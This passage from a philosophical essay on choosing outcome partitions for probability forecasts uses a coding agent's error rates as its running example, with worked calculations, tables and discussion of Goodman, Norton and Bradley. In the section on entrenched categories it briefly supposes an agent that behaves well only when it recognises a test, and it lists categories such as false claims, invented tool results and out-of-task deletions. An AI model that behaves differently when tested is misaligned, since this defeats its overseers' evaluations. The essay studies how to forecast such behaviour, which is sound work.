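Judging something irrelevant then means judging probabilities. *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* (Hájek, 2023) raises a similar problem for reference classes. The right class for estimating how long Hájek will live seems to depend on all the relevant evidence, but it is unclear how to decide what is relevant without appealing to probabilities.

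White's side has a good reply, which is that people can often compare reasons without having any probabilities in mind. If a witness saw one of two identical twins leave a building, a detective can see that there is no more reason to suspect one than the other, and only then conclude that each has a probability of 1/2. *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances* notes that this version of the principle also doesn't treat a lack of evidence as symmetry. Duncan adds that if evidence made sense only in terms of probabilities, it would be a mystery why anything counted as evidence.

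The detective's argument isn't circular, since "no more reason to suspect one than the other" isn't yet a number. But once a forecaster judges that the evidence supports all five of the agent's cells equally, each must get 20%, because the probabilities must sum to 100%. A colleague who judges that it supports "acceptable" and "misbehaviour" equally must give each 50%. Both accept the same principle and the same rules of probability, so they disagree only about which outcomes the evidence supports equally, and the principle can't settle that.

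Norton would deny that "no reason to prefer" is a judgement of probability. He thinks a completely ignorant person can make that judgement about any uncertain proposition and its negation, which is why he doubts that any partition is privileged. His reading avoids the circularity but gives no probabilities. To get them, the forecaster has to mean something stronger than the absence of a reason, but for exclusive outcomes it is hard to see how "equally well supported" differs from "equally probable". Van Fraassen considers it settled that neither indifference nor any other logical ground determines a unique probability, and *Impermissive Bayesianism* argues that White's defence of indifference fails.

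For twins or playing cards, this circularity does little harm, because nobody disputes the comparison. Hájek's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that reducing all probabilities to cases of equal probability would still be an achievement. Many people find it easier to judge that two things are equally likely than to give one of them a probability of 37%. However, people do dispute the comparison for the agent's five cells.

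### Symmetry in the process

A forecaster can also look for physical symmetry in whatever produces the outcomes, which Norton distinguishes from symmetry of evidence. In a physical symmetry, every fact that favours one outcome has a matching fact that favours each of the others, whether or not anyone knows them. He thinks physical symmetry is the more reliable basis for probabilities in cases such as dice and darts.

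North (2010) argues in *An Empirical Approach to Symmetry and Probability* that inferences from symmetry succeed for empirical reasons, and that symmetries known without experience never have to constrain anyone's probabilities. The philosopher Michael Strevens likewise holds that experience justifies such inferences, provided they rest on symmetries in the mechanism.

Sometimes a forecaster needs to know very little about the mechanism. Suppose a wheel has alternating red and black sectors of equal width, and stopping in any red sector is at most 5% more or less likely than stopping in the black sector after it. The probability of red must then be between about 48.7% and 51.2%, however fast the person spinning the wheel usually spins it. This premise involves probabilities, but it is much weaker than the conclusion that red and black are almost equally likely, and people can test it by watching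 how much spins vary.

A developer can build this kind of symmetry into a test of the coding agent. Suppose the agent has to choose between tools A and B, which do the same job, and the software randomly shuffles their order in the prompt before each run. If the agent picks the first tool on the list 80% of the time and ignores the names, the probability that it picks A is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50%.

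The probability of A would still be 50% if the agent picked the first tool 95% of the time. Equal shares for A and B are therefore justified however strongly the agent prefers the first position, as long as it ignores the tools' names. If it picked A 90% of the time when A came first and 40% of the time when A came second, the probability of A would be 65%.

The agent's faults have no comparable symmetry. The model's probabilities for its next token are usually very unequal. A developer may know exactly how a program drew the random numbers for training, but nobody has shown that for each draw leading to false claims, an equally likely draw leads to needless requests for confirmation. Process symmetry can therefore justify equal probabilities for the random numbers, but not for the kinds of behaviour they produce.

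Sceptics may ask how the developer knows that the shuffling is even. The answer will rely on past trials or tests of similar software, so it assumes that the past is some guide to the future. Norton accepts this. His material theory of induction, developed in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* (2024), holds that particular facts, rather than a universal rule, justify inductive inferences. Those facts need support from other inferences, and the support may eventually run in a circle, as when historical and radiocarbon dates support each other.

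At some point, people still have to accept something without further support. Bradley, in *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, considers a bet on some dice. A person who takes for granted that they are fair knows the probabilities, but someone betting on the same dice without that assumption has to learn them. He thinks that deciding what to take for granted requires scientific good sense as well as rationality. This circle shouldn't worry the developer much, because anyone can test the shuffling software thousands of times without running the agent, which gives evidence for the premise that is independent of the agent's behaviour.

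### The decision at stake

In a 2009 paper, Michael Smithson considers how a rational person's preferences may determine which partition to use. One way to apply this idea is to separate two outcomes only if they call for different responses.

Suppose a customer can respond to a finished run in three ways. If the agent made a false claim or invented a tool result, the customer should rerun the tests. If it changed something outside the task, the customer should restore the files. Otherwise, including when the agent asked for a needless confirmation, the customer can accept the work. Grouping outcomes by response merges the five cells into three. This grouping depends on what the customer cares about and assumes nothing about how likely any outcome is, so justifying it this way isn't circular.

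That is a good reason to report the probabilities of these three cells, but not to make them equal. People's values can determine what they want to know, but shouldn't change how likely an agent is to lie. Suppose the customer gave each cell 1/3, then installed software that automatically reverses any change outside the task. "Restore the files" is no longer a separate response, so only two cells remain. If those are also made equal, the probability that the agent makes a false claim or invents a result rises from 1/3 to 1/2 just because the customer installed backup software.

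A defender of this approach can agree and use the decision only to choose the questions. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs the probability of rain and can ignore the shape of the clouds, so the choice to forecast rain isn't arbitrary. Höltgen's result about outcomes of equal utility supports merging them on similar grounds when a person wants to predict a total cost.

Deciding whether a split is worthwhile takes more than values, however. Suppose the developer considers dividing actions outside the task into edits and deletions. Looking for deletions would take a reviewer one minute per run, while a deletion that nobody notices costs ten hours, or 600 minutes. If p is the probability of a deletion and the reviewer would always catch it, the check pays for itself when

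600 × p > 1,

which means that p is above about 0.17%. The developer therefore needs a rough probability of deletion before deciding whether to have a cell for it.

This mutual adjustment usually works because the first estimate can be very rough. If similar agents deleted files in between 0.3% and 2% of runs, the check is worthwhile anywhere in that range. The developer can then count deletions, and if there are only 4 in 10,000 runs, stop looking for them. But the rough estimate can't come from assigning equal probability to the six cells, because that would put deletions at 17% and justify the check even if deletions almost never happened.

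One serious weakness is that if the first estimate is too low, the developer never creates the cell, and nobody finds out that the agent is deleting files. An estimate that is too high gets corrected once the developer starts counting deletions. To catch low estimates as well, reviewers have to read some runs without relying on the current list. The more damage an outcome can do, the less a low estimate should count against giving it a cell. If an unnoticed deletion did 1,000 times as much damage, the threshold would fall to about 1 in 600,000, and few developers could be confident that the true rate was lower than that.

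### Categories that have worked before

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed why a good record in earlier forecasts can't be the whole reason for choosing a category. Many people would choose categories on that basis. If the rate of false claims in testing has been close to the rate after release for the last five models, it seems sensible to keep false claims as a category for the sixth.

Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". An emerald is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every green emerald examined before that date is therefore also grue. The evidence up to then fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but only the second implies that the emeralds not yet examined are blue.

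We can construct the same problem for the coding agent. Call a run "type X" if it is acceptable and takes place before release, or if it contains misbehaviour and takes place after release. Suppose 900 of 1,000 test runs were acceptable. All the test runs took place before release, so the same 900 were type X. A forecaster who expects the rate of acceptable runs to continue predicts 10% misbehaviour after release, while one who expects the rate of type X runs to continue predicts 90%.

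Both forecasters used raw frequencies, without equal shares or pseudo-counts. Their forecasts still differ because neither partition refines the other. Each forecaster assumed that a particular rate would stay the same.

We can't reject type X just because its definition mentions the release. Someone who had grown up with X and Y would have to define an acceptable run as "type X before release and type Y afterwards", which also mentions it. Goodman's own answer was that "green" is entrenched because people have often used it, and other words for the same things, to make predictions, whereas they have hardly ever used "grue". When two predictions fit the record equally well, we should prefer the one with the more entrenched terms. A new category can also gain some entrenchment by belonging to a familiar kind.

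One objection is that this rests on human habits, which don't determine what emeralds are like. Goodman's best defence is that he was not trying to prove that the future will fit our words. He thought people justify rules of inference by their fit with the particular inferences they accept, and justify those inferences by their fit with the rules. They adjust each to the other, revising whichever they are less willing to keep. He recognised that this was circular but considered the circle virtuous. Still, nothing guarantees that two groups with different habits would end up with the same categories.

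Entrenchment gives the developer a reason to ignore X and Y, but not to prefer five cells to two, because "misbehaviour" and "false claim" are both ordinary categories with long histories. The grue problem and entrenchment therefore have little bearing on most arguments about lists of faults.

A category like type X may still be the right one if the agent behaves well only when it recognises a test. Test runs would then be mostly acceptable and runs after release might not be, as the forecaster who used type X predicted. The familiar category has the better history, but it would give the wrong forecast. Evidence about what causes the agent's behaviour, including whether it can tell tests from real tasks, would be more useful here than the history of any word. Norton's material theory leads to the same advice, since it bases inferences on facts about their subject matter.

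Choosing a method because it gives the results we want is harder to defend. Carnap preferred to give equal weight to each possible number of yeses because forecasters can then learn from experience. *On the Principle of Indifference* cites the objection that this choice is ad hoc, and notes that Carnap proved that infinitely many other weightings also allow learning. It adds that his weighting allows learning even when there is nothing to learn. Suppose an urn is known to contain equal numbers of black and white balls, and someone draws a ball and puts it back. If that ball is black, Carnap's method gives the next one a 2/3 probability of being black, when it should be 1/2. Getting the right probability requires using the fact that the colours are equally common, which a preference for learning doesn't provide.

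### Using several probabilities at once

A forecaster who can't justify one partition could keep the probabilities from several. Bradley defends this approach, which represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions. He thinks a single number may suggest more certainty than the evidence supports and lead people to look for the best action when they don't know enough to find it.

After one misbehaving run in 20, adding half a pseudo-count per cell gave misbehaviour a probability of 7.1% with two cells and 13.3% with five. The forecaster can report both figures or the range between them, much as Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model gives a range.

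A range can still help with a decision. Suppose the developer has three choices, with these values per run:

| Choice | Value of an acceptable run | Value of a run with misbehaviour | Average value if misbehaviour has probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without review | 1 | −9 | 1 − 10p |
| Release with human review | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.2 − p |
| Don't release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Releasing without review is best if p is below 8.9%, and releasing with review is best if p is between 8.9% and 20%. Above 20%, the developer shouldn't release the agent. If p could be anywhere from 7.1% to 13.3%, the developer can rule out withholding the agent but can't choose between the other two options. One of the rules Bradley discusses, Isaac Levi's E-admissibility, gives this answer because it permits any action that is best under at least one probability in the set.

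Bradley accepts that such answers are often incomplete. He thinks people shouldn't expect rationality to identify one right action in every situation, and that under severe uncertainty it may only rule some actions out. This seems reasonable, but a developer who has to choose between releasing with and without review will need a further reason, and may end up relying on one of the two numbers anyway.

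White raised another objection based on dilation, in which learning something makes a precise probability vague. Suppose the forecaster has no idea whether the agent has a hidden flaw, and represents this by the whole range from 0 to 1. A colleague who knows the answer takes a fair coin, writes the true answer ("flaw" or "no flaw") on the heads side and the false one on the tails side, and covers the original markings. The coin lands with "flaw" facing up, so it landed heads if and only if the agent has the flaw. Before the toss, the probability of heads was 1/2. If the forecaster learns nothing about the flaw from the toss, the probability of heads now seems to range from 0 to 1.

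White found this absurd, since everyone still knows that the coin is fair. Bradley defends sets of probabilities against the objection. A defender can say that the toss connected a question with a known probability to one the forecaster knew nothing about, so a less precise answer is unsurprising. This seems fair, although it is still strange that a forecaster could know in advance that seeing either word would make the forecast worse.

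Using a set doesn't completely avoid choosing a partition either, because someone has to decide which partitions to include. If a critic adds a list of 20 faults, with half a pseudo-count for each, the probability of misbehaviour becomes 36.1%. Keeping the agent back is then the best choice under one member of the set, so the developer can no longer rule it out. If the set included every possible list and every way of dividing acceptable runs, the probability would range from almost 0 to almost 1. Walley's model avoids this, but a forecaster still has to choose its total number of pseudo-counts.

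### Fixing the list by convention

The last option is to admit that the choice is partly arbitrary, fix a list of outcomes in advance, and show what the results would have been with other lists. Scientists sometimes avoid circular reasoning by adopting a convention. Norton gives an example from Einstein's work on relativity. Comparing distant clocks using a light signal requires knowing how fast light travels in each direction, but measuring its speed in one direction requires clocks that already agree. Einstein stipulated that light takes the same time both ways. Philosophers still dispute whether this is really a convention, and Norton is inclined to think that it isn't.

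A stipulation of this kind is acceptable if no possible evidence could count against it. Choosing which rates to publish nearly meets this condition. The choice doesn't change a coherent forecast for misbehaviour, so developers could simply agree on a list to make their reports comparable.

Choosing the cells that receive pseudo-counts is different, because the choice changes the forecast. A forecaster who started with two cells expects misbehaviour in about 71 of the next 1,000 runs, while one who started with five expects it in about 133. The results will show which forecast was closer. The choice of cells is therefore more like Dalton's formula HO for water than Einstein's rule for clocks. It is a provisional guess made for lack of evidence, and it can be wrong even if it is called a convention.

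Fixing the list in advance, as Williams and colleagues did, still stops a developer from redrawing the categories until the forecasts look good, but it doesn't prevent a biased choice at the start. A developer could register a two-cell partition because it would give a low probability of misbehaviour after a short test.

Reporting the results under alternative outcome lists shows how much they depend on the choice of list. The following table uses half a pseudo-count per cell and the three release options above.

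| Kinds of misbehaviour on the list | Forecast after 1 misbehaving run in 20 | Best choice | Forecast after 100 in 2,000 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1% | Release without review | 5.0% | Release without review |
| 4 | 13.3% | Release with review | 5.1% | Release without review |
| 5 | 15.2% | Release with review | 5.1% | Release without review |
| 20 | 36.1% | Don't release | 5.5% | Release without review |

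The choice of list determines the decision after 20 runs, but all four lists lead to the same decision after 2,000 runs, so there is no need to prove any of them correct.

A critic can still question the choice of rival lists. A developer might include only lists that agree with each other, and judging which lists are reasonable may require the probabilities that the exercise was meant to avoid. One answer is to calculate how long a list would have to be to change the decision. After one misbehaving run in 20, naming two kinds of misbehaviour instead of one is enough to make review worthwhile. After 100 misbehaving runs in 2,000, the list would have to name 171 kinds. Even if the developer and the critic never agree on the right list, they can probably agree that 171 kinds is more than either has in mind.
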